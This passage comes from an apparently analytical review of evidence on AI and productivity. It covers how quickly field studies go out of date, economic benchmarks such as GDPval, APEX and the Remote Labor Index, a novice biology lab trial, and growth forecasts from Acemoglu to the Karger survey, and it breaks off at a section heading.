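Researchers design a study, recruit participants and get approval from an ethics committee. They then run the study, analyze the data and usually post a preprint or working paper, which other experts have not yet reviewed. METR collected data for its first developer trial between February and June 2025, and the paper came out in July. Journal review comes last, and its length varies widely. The consulting experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues took two and a half years to go from working paper to journal article, while Noy and Zhang's writing experiment appeared in *Science* less than eight months after ChatGPT's launch.

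Journal review causes only part of the delay. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 studies that tested AI models and were published between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model each study tested was a median of 281 days old at publication (395 days for journal articles and 56 days for preprints). One article came out three days after acceptance, but its newest model was already about 287 days old. Iacono picked the 40 studies by hand from candidates that an AI model helped to find, so the medians may not hold for research in general.

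In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) analyzed 11,628 papers and estimated each model's age from the names in the title and abstract. The average age at publication rose from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in the second quarter of 2026. Randomized trials, which provide some of the most careful evidence, tested models about 14 months older than those in other empirical studies.

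Bin Tareaf and colleagues blame researchers' choice of models rather than the slowness of trials, because the difference disappeared among studies of model families still getting new releases. That inference looks weak because this group included only 22 randomized trials, and the method seems to date a family by its latest release, which would make an old trial of GPT-4 look recent. A trial that started with a current model could also count as a trial of a discontinued one if the developer dropped the family before the paper appeared.

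Some of the lag comes from researchers choosing older models when newer ones are available. Cruces and colleagues ran their experiment in Argentina between September and November 2025 with GPT-4.1, although OpenAI had released GPT-5 in August. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, compared the models in 12,668 papers with the strongest model available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points on Epoch AI's capability index, a little less than the 12 points that typically separate one generation of models from the next. However, most papers don't say when they tested the models, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed 180 days before publication. The gap was only 3.52 points in the 746 papers that gave a date.

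The longest delay often comes after publication, while others keep citing the result. In May 2026 Cruces and colleagues reasonably summarized the customer-support study as part of the existing evidence, but the assistant in that study had reached most of its users by early 2021. The wording of papers adds to the problem. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general rather than the models tested, so readers may not realize that a finding applies to models from a particular time.

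Differences in the age of the data can also distort comparisons between kinds of evidence. METR (2026) notes that productivity gains tend to be larger in surveys than in experiments, but that most of the experiments used data from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys took place in 2025 or later. Survey respondents probably exaggerate their gains, but better tools could explain part of the difference.

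### Five studies and the best models of their time

In the table, the best model is the publicly released model generally considered the most capable at the time. In some months, several models were close in capability.

| Study | Model tested | Fieldwork, and best model then | First release, and best model then | Journal publication, and best model then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Assistant based on GPT-3 | From fall 2020: GPT-3 | April 2023: GPT-4 | May 2025: OpenAI's o3 |
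| Consulting | GPT-4 | 2023: GPT-4 | September 2023: GPT-4 | March 2026: Claude Opus 4.6 |
| First developer trial | Mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | February to June 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then o3 | July 2025: o3 | None by March 2026 |
| Developer repeat | Mixed, including the agents Claude Code and Codex | From August 2025: GPT-5, then Claude Opus 4.5 | February 2026: Claude Opus 4.6 | None by March 2026 |
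| Business problem in Argentina | GPT-4.1 | September to November 2025: GPT-5, then Claude Opus 4.5 | February 2026: Claude Opus 4.6 | None by May 2026 |

The consulting study's working paper described the best model available, but that model was three years old by the time the journal article appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues released the first draft of their customer-support study about a month after GPT-4 came out, so many economists first read about its GPT-3 assistant while they were trying out GPT-4.

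The Copilot experiments at Microsoft and two other companies had a similar history. Microsoft's began in September 2022, and Cruces and colleagues still listed the paper on the experiments as forthcoming in May 2026.

### The lag in time horizons

A simple formula converts a lag into a difference in time horizon:

*G* = 2^(*L*/*D*)

*L* is the lag, *D* is the time the horizon takes to double, and *G* is how many times longer the newer model's horizon is. If the horizon doubles every four months, a 12-month lag gives *G* = 2³ = 8.

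The factors for successive delays multiply. Suppose a study takes eight months from the start of fieldwork to a preprint, takes another 16 months to reach a journal, and is a year old when a forecaster cites it. These delays give factors of 4, 16 and 8, which multiply to 512. The formula gives the same result for the three years between GPT-4's release and the consulting study's journal publication.

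The formula only roughly matches actual models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour. Claude Opus 4.6 came out a year later with a horizon of 719 minutes, according to Dubach, a blogger on technology and economics. That is a 12-fold increase, while the formula predicts an 8-fold one. Over a longer period, the formula overestimates growth. METR's January 2026 estimates gave GPT-4 a horizon of 3.5 minutes, so the horizon grew about 205-fold in the 35 months between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, while the formula predicts about 430-fold.

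The assumed doubling time matters most for long lags. If it is 165 days, as METR estimated from its earlier set of tasks, rather than four months, the factor for a one-year lag falls from 8 to 4.6, and the factor for a three-year lag falls from 512 to about 100. METR corrected its method in March 2026 and lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut equals only 1.3 months of progress at a four-month doubling time, but mixing old and new figures will give the wrong ratio.

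An eightfold longer horizon does not make a worker eight times as productive. Suppose an older tool doubles a worker's speed on 20% of a job, and a newer one with an eightfold longer horizon doubles it on 40%. The time saved rises from 10% to 20%, so the worker gets 12.5% more done per hour than with the older tool. The formula shows how much the tested technology has changed since the study, but a forecaster needs other evidence to estimate how much that change raises productivity.

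### Results that age quickly and results that may last

Estimates of productivity gains become outdated quickly because the gains depend on what the model can do and how people use it. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a review of AI in software development, warns that findings about early versions of Copilot may not apply to the agents of 2026. Findings about which tasks AI can't do become outdated just as fast, since a later model might pass the business case that GPT-4 failed.

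Iacono proposes updating individual claims rather than whole papers. He expects claims about accuracy or rankings to need checking after each major release, and findings about trust, learning or workflow to last longer. He has not tested this classification, and he points out that even findings about people depend partly on which model those people used.

Developers may well keep overestimating how much AI speeds them up as models improve, because they still won't see how long the same task would have taken without it. In METR's repeat study, too, developers reported much larger speedups than the 6% that TFD estimated from the data, though the tasks they withheld may explain part of the difference.

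Checking AI's work will probably also keep taking effort as long as models make mistakes that are hard to spot, though it may take less if AI does more of the checking. AI will probably remain better at some tasks than others, but in 2026 the consulting study's finding that skilled people can trust AI on tasks it does badly is more reliable than its example of such a task.

### How much the lag weakens field evidence

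The lag gives forecasters a serious reason to discount field studies, because no trial has tested the models they care about most. Newer models are usually better, so an average over studies from 2020 to 2025 will tend to understate what current tools can do.

Many workers also use older or simpler tools, so an older study may describe an ordinary office better than a launch-day benchmark score does. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a regularly updated research review by aleximas, cites Brynjolfsson's observation that most businesses still use AI for narrow tasks such as translation or summarizing, while a small group of heavy users give whole projects to agents. If offices always stay about two years behind, the gains will arrive two years later but grow just as fast. Programmers seem to lag less. Half of the technical workers in METR's early-2026 survey regularly used Claude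 Code, although the people who answered were probably keener on AI than most.

Benchmarks go out of date too. Models saturated FrontierMath Tier 4 in about 14 months, and OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified after 18. The papers audited by Iacono and by Gringras and Salahshoor mostly test models on set tasks, and they had also fallen behind the newest models. Still, benchmarks have an advantage over field studies, because running a new model on the old tasks takes only days.

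The developer repeat is the most direct test of whether the lag affects the results, because METR used the same design with newer tools. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, compared with 19% more in the original trial. Taken at face value, AI's effect on their speed improved by a factor of about 1.45, a useful but modest change. The horizon formula gives a factor of 2.8 over the six months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release to the start of the repeat, and models kept improving while the repeat was under way.

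The repeat study is missing some tasks and developers, so it can't establish how much a longer horizon improves productivity. But it shows that the lag can matter a great deal even when the change in productivity is small, since a few months were enough to turn an apparent slowdown into an apparent speedup.

### Ways to shorten the lag

Shorter trials, which METR is already considering for other reasons, are the most obvious remedy. Cutting the fieldwork from four months to two weeks would shorten the lag by almost one doubling of the time horizon. But a short trial misses effects that take time, such as what the customer-support agents seem to have learned from their assistant. Some outcomes can't be measured quickly. In a Swedish trial of AI in breast-cancer screening, researchers reported in 2023 that screen-reading work had fallen by 44%, but they could not report until 2026 how many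 cancers had appeared between screenings.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that researchers can replace the model during the study. A protocol could specify the newest available model instead of naming one. Researchers would then need to record the model used for each task and keep randomizing after each change, or they would get an average across several models. Separate estimates for each model would be less precise. If METR had spread the 246 tasks in its first trial evenly over three models, the margin of error for each would have been about 32 percentage points instead of 18. The design is more practical in a large company than in a trial with 16 people.

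A standing panel, which follows the same people over time, would avoid recruiting from scratch for every new model. METR wants to survey its respondents again, partly to compare the gains they predicted for 2027 with the gains they report then. This would expose unrealistic predictions, but both the predictions and the later reports could still be wrong. A panel that also randomly assigned access to new models would be more informative.

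METR (2026) tried a faster method, analyzing 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from seven staff members in January 2026 and publishing the results in February. An AI model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time the staff had actually spent. The estimated savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold. The method is cheap and up to date, but it relies on a model's estimate instead of a control group. Staff may also have used Claude Code on tasks that suited it or that they would not have done by hand, which would make the savings look larger than the gain in useful work.

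Only three of the 40 studies Iacono examined clearly included updated results from a successor model. He recommends that researchers choose a small set of difficult cases in advance and run them on a newer model before publication. This would work well for tests of models alone, but it can't show how much a newer model helps the people who use it.

Better reporting would help readers judge a study's age, though it would not speed up research. Only half of the randomized medical trials that named a model specified the version, and 18.4% of the full papers that Gringras and Salahshoor checked gave a testing date. They propose a 13-item checklist, which journals would enforce, and want funders to pay for access to newer models. Regularly updated reviews can also shorten how long people cite old results without noticing newer ones. The aleximas review includes studies up to March 2026, with AI-drafted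 summaries that its writer checks by hand. It lists studies by release date, with a note that they may have taken place earlier, so the customer-support study appears under 2025.

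## Studies that measure capability and productivity on the same work

A faster trial would still show only how much one model helps one group of workers. To predict the effect of a better model, forecasters need to know how productivity changes as models improve. The most direct way to find out is to test several models on the same work. One economist has done this with office tasks. Other researchers have built benchmarks from work people were paid to do.

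### An experiment with 13 models

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, ran a preregistered trial with more than 500 managers, consultants and data analysts. Merali randomly assigned each person to work without AI or with one of 13 language models, which differed in release date and in the computing power used to train them. Most participants came from Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. About 90% of applicants failed the screening, and 79% of those who passed had at least three years' experience in their field.

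The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Some were analytical, such as deciding from test results whether a shop should adopt a new checkout page, or writing a memo on which steel supplier to choose. Others had several steps and needed other software, such as building a project schedule in a spreadsheet. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable answer and another $15 if an experienced professional graded it 5 or higher out of 7.

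Participants seemed to finish about 8% faster with each year of model progress (95% confidence interval roughly 0.5% to 15%). Merali attributes 56% of this improvement to more computing power and 44% to better algorithms, but the data hardly support such a precise split. A tenfold increase in computing power cut the time by an estimated 6%, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 16% cut to a 6% increase.

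The 8% figure also mixes the effect of having AI with the effect of having a newer model, because Merali treated people without AI as if they had used a model from November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. If every model saved people the same 10%, the control group would still be slower than everyone later on the timeline, and a line through the data would slope downward as if newer models were better. The estimate for computing power avoids this problem because it covers only people who had AI, but it is not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore only modest evidence that newer models save more time.

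### Why an 81% gain can accompany a 9% saving

Merali also reports that access to any of the 13 models raised base earnings per minute by 81%. The average time per task fell by only about 140 seconds, or 9% of the control group's 1,600 seconds, and this drop could be due to chance.

The two figures differ so much mainly because Merali averaged each person's earnings per minute. Suppose two people each take 30 minutes to earn $15, which is $0.50 a minute. With AI, one takes 10 minutes and the other takes 50, so they earn $1.50 and $0.30 a minute, an average of $0.90. The measure has risen by 80%, although the pair still needs an hour in total to finish two tasks. The baseline inflates the percentage further. Merali divided the gain by $0.69 a minute, a starting value from the statistical model. Dividing by the control group's plain average of $0.98 would make the gain 57%.

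Merali starts from the 81% to estimate that AI could raise American productivity by about 20% over ten years. Starting from the 9% time saving instead, and keeping every other assumption, gives less than 8%. Neither calculation counts the improvement in quality, for which the evidence is stronger. Access to AI raised the average grade by 0.6 points, compared with a control group average of 3.6.

### Analytical and multi-step tasks

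AI raised total earnings, including bonuses, by $1.58 a minute on analytical tasks and by $0.34 a minute on multi-step tasks (p = 0.043 for the difference). Participants used a text-only chat window with few tools, so a model could suggest what to put in a project schedule but probably couldn't build the spreadsheet. An agent that can operate other software might do better.

Merali also concludes that models are improving faster at analytical work, where each year of model progress cut task time by 10.7%, than at multi-step work, where it cut task time by 4.8%. The evidence for this is thin, because the figures became 10.5% and 9.6% after Merali adjusted for participants' backgrounds. The experiment shows that chatbots helped less with multi-step tasks, but not that progress on those tasks was slower.

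### When people make a good answer worse

In the part of the study most useful for comparing benchmarks with productivity, 11 of the models did the analytical tasks alone, and professionals graded their answers on the same scale as the participants' work.

People without AI averaged 3.5 out of 7. Models working alone scored about half a point higher for each tenfold increase in computing power, and the best averaged more than 6. People working with AI averaged about 4.35 no matter how powerful their model was. Participants with weak models improved on what the models wrote, while those with the strongest models handed in worse work than the model would have produced alone.

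Merali suggests that people can improve only answers close to their own level and make better ones worse. Participants may also have given the model only part of the assignment, or stopped as soon as an answer looked good enough. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The pattern resembles one in the BCG experiment, where consultants who copied more of GPT-4's work on product development got better grades.

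Scores on a benchmark that tests models alone could therefore rise steeply while the quality of assisted work stays the same. This would be less of a problem for forecasts if employers let the strongest models work alone, but good grades on these tasks don't show that a company could do without the person, because the tasks were short and had no consequences.

### Three benchmarks made from paid work

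*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents an OpenAI benchmark covering 44 occupations. These are the mainly digital occupations that pay the most in total wages within the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, each with a request, any files needed and a finished product. For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared models' work with the professional's, without being told which was which. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the professional 47.6% of the time.

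Mercor, a company that connects experts with paid projects, made the AI Productivity Index, or APEX. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) covers four jobs: investment banking associate, management consultant, corporate lawyer and primary care doctor. Experts wrote 100 cases for each job. Each case has source documents and a list of about 15 things that a good answer should contain. Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro checks each answer against the list. A model's score is the average share of items it gets right, and GPT-5 scored highest, at 67.0%.

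*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an AI agent can do a freelancer's whole project. The researchers bought most of the 240 projects from freelancers on the hiring website Upwork. The projects include architectural drawings, animation, product design and data analysis, and total over 6,000 hours of work. Human evaluators look at the client's brief, the freelancer's work and the AI's work, and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good. At launch, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects.

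According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, the rise from 2.5% to 16.1% took place between October 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored the 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Evaluators could test it on only 218 projects before the U.S. government restricted access, but it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the others. The rise came from better supporting software as well as better models. The Center for AI Safety, which helped create the index, says it gave the newer models better software in a post quoted in Human Progress' *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

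| | GDPval | APEX | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time a professional needs | About 7 hours | 2.7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Judge | Experts in the same occupation | A language model | Trained human evaluators |
| What counts as success | Work at least as good as the expert's | Each item on a checklist | A whole project that a client would accept |
| Best score in these sources | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1, 2025) | 67.0% (GPT-5, November 2025) | 16.1% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |

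The scores for GDPval and APEX are about a year old, and newer models have probably passed them.

### Why the three scores differ so much

The scores depend heavily on what counts as success. APEX gives partial credit, so a model can score 67% without completing a single case. In one banking example, the model has to calculate ten figures about the sale of a company. An answer with three wrong figures scores 70%, though a client could hardly use it and the Remote Labor Index would give it no credit.

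GDPval's standard is also strict, because a usable answer fails if the expert's was better. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review GPT-5's losing answers. The experts called the answer "bad" or "catastrophic" in about 29% of their ratings, and acceptable or better than the professional's in the rest. GPT-5 officially scored 39%, but counting those acceptable or better answers would put its share of usable work at roughly 80%.

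The benchmarks also cover different kinds of work. APEX contains only work on documents, which models handle comparatively well. The Remote Labor Index has many visual projects and leaves out back-end software development, one of AI's strengths, because evaluators could not easily judge it on a website. Its projects are longer too, and models did worse on longer tasks in GDPval.

Even the ranking of models can reverse from one benchmark to another. Claude Opus 4.1 came first on GDPval, where experts saw the slides and documents and liked its formatting. On APEX, which checks the content of an answer, it came last of ten models and GPT-5 came first. A company choosing between the two models would need to know whether it cared more about a document's appearance or its calculations.

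Evaluators' judgments are another source of uncertainty. On GDPval, two experts agreed 71% of the time. Scale Labs, which publishes the Remote Labor Index leaderboard, reports 94.4% agreement, but agreement would be high even by chance because almost every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time.

Like other benchmarks, all three give the model a clear request and the files it needs. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) review GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a newer benchmark, APEX-Agents. They expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on these benchmarks rise, but they argue that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could take over whole professions.

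### What a leaderboard's economic columns add

Zhu collected scores for 421 model configurations and, among the 96 with complete scores, found no separate factor, or shared ability, behind the four economic benchmarks: GDPval, a test of command-line work, and two tests in which an agent handles multi-step requests. A general leaderboard that lists GDPval next to tests of science or mathematics suggests that it measures something different, which this result does not support.

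A second test, which Zhu had planned before collecting the data, seemed to give the opposite answer. Zhu hid the scores on one benchmark and predicted them from the other eleven. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation in the economic benchmarks, while three factors explained 81%. Using three factors instead of the average reduced the pooled prediction error by 0.037 (interval 0.019 to 0.055).

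That error is a squared distance on a scale where 1 is the usual spread between models. Without the squaring, the typical miss fell from 0.47 to 0.43 of that spread. The error fell with simple linear prediction methods but rose with two methods based on decision trees, which predicted less well overall.

A model's overall score gives a buyer most of the information in the economic columns, and looking at the columns separately helps slightly. Similarly, a student's average grade is a good guide to her grade in French, and knowing that she is better at languages than at science improves the guess a little. That improvement doesn't show that French draws on an ability separate from everything else she does at school.

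A high GDPval rating is therefore mostly another sign that a model is good in general, and often that it is new. Buyers can learn more by comparing models released at about the same time. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out within days of each other and ranked in opposite order on GDPval and APEX.

Zhu's analysis doesn't show whether the four economic benchmarks add anything as a group, because the other three were still used as predictors whenever one was hidden. It also can't show whether any column on the leaderboard predicts what a business would gain, because all the data come from there.

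### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Models can also score well on a subject without being much help to people doing hands-on work. In a randomized trial, 153 novices attempted a series of biology laboratory procedures, some with access to AI models from mid-2025. Similar models had done well on written biology tests, but 5.2% of the people with AI completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

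Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 with AI and five out of 76 without it, so one more success with AI would have made the two groups almost equal. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly nine points lower with AI to six points higher. AI could therefore have greatly reduced the completion rate or nearly doubled it.

The trial was too small to reliably detect anything but a very large effect on completion. If AI had truly doubled the rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting it. For an 80% chance, the researchers would have needed about 640 people or, at the trial's actual size, a true rate of about 22% with AI.

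Completing a whole sequence is a demanding measure because it requires passing every step. If novices have a 50% chance of passing each of four steps, about 6% will finish. If AI raises the chance to 60% at every step, about 13% will finish, an improvement of a size that this trial would probably have missed. Success at individual steps is a more sensitive measure, but someone who needs the final product gains little from passing three steps out of four.

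The result still rules out the possibility that a model with expert-level answers would turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, as the test scores might have suggested. Even at the top of the interval, nearly nine in ten people with AI would have failed. A written test checks whether the model can give the right answer, but a beginner has to know what to ask, carry out the instructions and notice when something has gone wrong. Laboratory mistakes may not show up until much later, unlike a bad suggestion in a customer-support chat. As with other trials, the result may not hold for newer models.

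### What a conversion rate would need

Forecasters would like to convert benchmark scores into productivity, for example as a percentage gain in output per hour for each extra point. Patwardhan and colleagues come closest to calculating such a rate for a benchmark. Using GDPval's tasks, they estimate the time saved when an expert reviews a model's answer and redoes the task if the answer isn't good enough. On average, GPT-5 takes about five minutes, the review takes 109, and an expert working alone takes 404. With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, they calculate that the expert would work 1.12 times as fast as without it. If they ignored the time spent on review and rework, GPT-5 would appear 90 times as fast as the expert.

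| Win rate (illustrative) | Expert's speed compared with working alone |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.93 |
| 40% | 1.14 |
| 60% | 1.47 |
| 80% | 2.08 |
| 100% | 3.56 |

Moving from 20% to 40% makes the expert 23% faster, while moving from 80% to 100% makes the expert 71% faster, so a fixed speedup per percentage point would be wrong for at least one of these ranges.

These are calculations, and nobody timed experts working this way. They assume reviewers catch every bad answer, and they omit the cost of serious mistakes. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing answers as catastrophic, for example because they would lead to physical harm. On the other hand, an expert can often repair a flawed answer instead of starting again. The Remote Labor Index also reports "autoflation", the fall in the total cost of its projects if a buyer uses the cheapest successful method for each. This measure assumes the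 buyer already knows which AI attempts succeeded, so it leaves out the cost of checking.

In Merali's data, each additional grade point a model scored on its own was associated with about 10% less observed working time on analytical tasks. Adjusting for participants' backgrounds reduces the estimate to about 2%, and neither estimate is distinguishable from zero. Higher model scores were associated with almost no improvement in the quality of the work.

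Estimating a good conversion rate between capability and productivity would require testing the same tasks with people alone, models alone, and people using models. Merali's experiment does this for analytical tasks. The biology trial compared people with and without AI, but the models' own scores came from written questions, not the laboratory procedures. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index use much more realistic work but don't include people working with the models.

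Researchers would also have to assign several models of different ability at random, and estimate the trend without counting the control group as an early model. They would need to measure quality, review time and the cost of errors along with speed, and give people enough time to learn the tool. To estimate Merali's 8% a year to within two percentage points, the same design would need about 7,000 participants instead of about 500.

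A practical first study could use GDPval's 220 public tasks. Experts would do each task once without AI and once with each of five models, with a new expert each time so that nobody had seen the task before. At the wages Patwardhan and colleagues use, the work would cost at most about $480,000, and one round of grading would cost about $114,000. The study would produce only 1,320 results, but comparing the same tasks across models would remove some of the noise. Researchers could then use the models' own scores on those tasks to estimate how benchmark scores convert into productivity.

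## How economists and forecasters turn the evidence into forecasts

Nobody has measured a conversion rate between AI capability and productivity, but economists who forecast growth have to choose numbers anyway. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared that year's Nobel prize in economics, estimated that AI would raise American productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. Skeptics often cite this figure. He got it by multiplying a few numbers together, so it is easy to check where each one came from.

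### From two experiments to 0.66%

Acemoglu started from a result called Hulten's theorem. If a technology makes some tasks slightly cheaper, the gain for the whole economy is approximately

productivity gain = share of GDP from the affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

Productivity here means total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital.

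Acemoglu estimated the share of affected tasks by multiplying two numbers. The first came from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had estimated which tasks could be done in half the time or less with a language model or software built on one. These "exposed" tasks make up about 20% of the economy. Firms will not automate all of them, because some would cost more to automate than they save. The second number came from a study of computer vision, which suggested that automation would be worthwhile for 23% of exposed tasks. Together they give an affected share of 4.6%.

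The cost saving came from field evidence. Acemoglu used an average labor saving of 27%, the midpoint between the 14% gain in the working paper on customer support and the 40% time saving in Noy and Zhang's writing experiment. The first figure counts issues per hour and the second measures time, but converting them to the same unit would lower the average only to 26%. Labor is also only part of what a task costs, and the 0.66% total implies a share of about 53%. The whole calculation is then

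0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.53 = 0.0066, or 0.66%

That is less than 0.07% a year. The economist Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) collects 14 such estimates and lists Acemoglu's total as 0.71%, the figure in an earlier version of Acemoglu's paper.

Acemoglu thought even this estimate might be too high, because the experiments used tasks such as summarizing, where it is fairly clear what a good result looks like and a model can learn from the best workers. Diagnosing a persistent cough is harder because the answer depends on the patient's history and there is no large set of confirmed diagnoses to learn from. Allowing for such tasks cut his estimate by about a quarter.

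### The inputs that assume AI stands still

The 20% describes what AI could do in 2023, and the 27% comes from studies of a GPT-3 assistant and an early version of ChatGPT. Acemoglu kept both numbers fixed for the whole decade. The 23% is a ten-year projection, but it covers only which tasks are worth automating and does not allow for better models taking on new ones. Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, complains that most academic forecasts extrapolate from existing AI in this way, as if it would never improve.

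Changing the inputs shows how much this matters.

| Illustrative change | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66% |
| AI can help with 50% of tasks instead of 20% | 1.6% |
| Automation pays for 80% of exposed tasks instead of 23% | 2.3% |
| The labor saving is 54% instead of 27% | 1.3% |
| All three | 11.4% |

No single change brings the forecast close to 1% a year, but the three together push it above 1% because the inputs multiply. Better models would probably raise all three inputs. A model that can do more tasks usually does the old ones better too, so the savings justify the cost of automation more often.

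The formula also caps the gain at 53%, the entire labor share, which it would give if AI did every task for free. Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes, so that number means little, but the cap shows that the method counts only cheaper ways of doing existing work, not new products or faster research. Acemoglu knew this and assumed that AI would not significantly improve science within ten years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical review, objects that he claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ones.

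The objection is fair if one reads 0.66% as a forecast of what AI will have done by 2034. People who quote the number rarely distinguish that forecast from an estimate of what the AI of 2023 would achieve if firms spent ten years adopting it, for which 0.66% is reasonable.

### Similar experiments, very different forecasts

Other economists have reached far higher estimates from similar evidence. In 2023 Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek assumed that AI would make people who do cognitive work 30% more productive, and that such work accounts for 60% of the economy. Multiplying the two gives an 18% gain, about 27 times Acemoglu's total. Their gain per task was close to his 27%. Most of the gap comes from applying it to 60% of the economy instead of 4.6%. They also did not reduce it to allow for costs other than labor, which doubled the gap. More workplace trials of the usual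 kind would not settle this, because they measure the gain on a task and the economists disagree mostly about how many tasks AI will make more efficient.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's framework but read the studies behind each input differently. Their median estimate was 0.68% a year, about as much in one year as Acemoglu expected in ten. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group, let the labor saving grow from 25% to 40% over several decades. The group still expected only 1.5% by 2035 because it kept the assumption that firms would automate 23% of exposed tasks.

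The highest forecasts come from modeling what would happen if AI could do all the work. Korinek and Donghyun Suh modeled full automation within 20 years and found growth of about 18% a year. An Epoch AI model gave 30%, although its lead author, Ege Erdil, said he did not expect that within ten years. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

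The main disagreement seems to be about how capable AI will become. Economists who assume AI will stay at its current level forecast almost no effect, and those who assume it will do everything forecast explosive growth. This is roughly Cunningham's view. He wrote in 2025, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) quotes this passage and disputes it.

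Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the disagreement to economists' concern about "weak links", the steps in production that AI can't speed up and that therefore limit everything else. Coey's example is a paper by the growth economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in which automation raises output by only 4% by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable sometime after 2100.

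### A survey that separates capabilities from effects

Karger and colleagues tested the two explanations by asking people for both kinds of forecast. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organizations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and they paid experts $100 an hour.

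Respondents first estimated the probability of each of three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. Respondents then forecast the economy as they expected it to turn out, and again assuming each scenario had come true.

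If outsiders have long timelines because they discount benchmarks, economists should have expected much slower progress than AI experts. They didn't.

| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | Growth, 2025–2029 | Same, if progress is rapid | Growth, 2045–2049 | Same, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 62% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
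| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 59% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists gave the moderate scenario a 47.4% probability and the rapid one 14.0%. Their forecast of 2.5% growth is above most official forecasts, which are around 2%, but barely above the recent US rate of 2.4%.

Their other answers show why they expected so much progress but changed their growth forecast so little. The median economist expected growth of 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighting these by the scenarios' probabilities gives 2.5%. Even if the median economist became certain of rapid progress, the forecast would rise by less than one percentage point. Economists and AI experts differ most clearly in the last column, where both groups assume the same rapid progress but disagree about its effect on the economy twenty years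 later.

The survey has weaknesses as a comparison of AI builders with outsiders. Nearly half of the AI experts work in policy, and only about 3% of the experts invited completed the survey. The economists who took part were younger and less cited than those invited, and only two were from the group of well-known economists. Karger and colleagues reweighted the answers by experience and region, which made little difference to the growth forecasts. They could not adjust for interest in AI, and someone willing to spend eight hours on the subject may take it more seriously than most economists do.

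### The reasons economists gave

Respondents also explained their forecasts in writing. Karger and colleagues used a language model to sort the explanations into themes and checked the results by hand. Economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity measurably. They also mentioned shortages of energy, chips and data centers, and problems largely unrelated to AI, such as trade wars, an aging population and falling immigration.

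Economists seem to have relied mostly on the history of earlier technologies. Neither benchmark scores nor workplace trials appear among the main themes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the same survey, the 20% of respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to write about scientific breakthroughs, which Acemoglu's calculation leaves out.

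This suggests that economists don't mainly have benchmarks in mind when they explain why growth will stay near its usual rate. It doesn't mean they ignored benchmarks, because the themes come from explanations of the economic forecasts, for which respondents already had the scenarios to work from. Someone who had followed benchmark scores would have had more reason to mention them when explaining the scenario probabilities.

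### Where the spread in forecasts comes from

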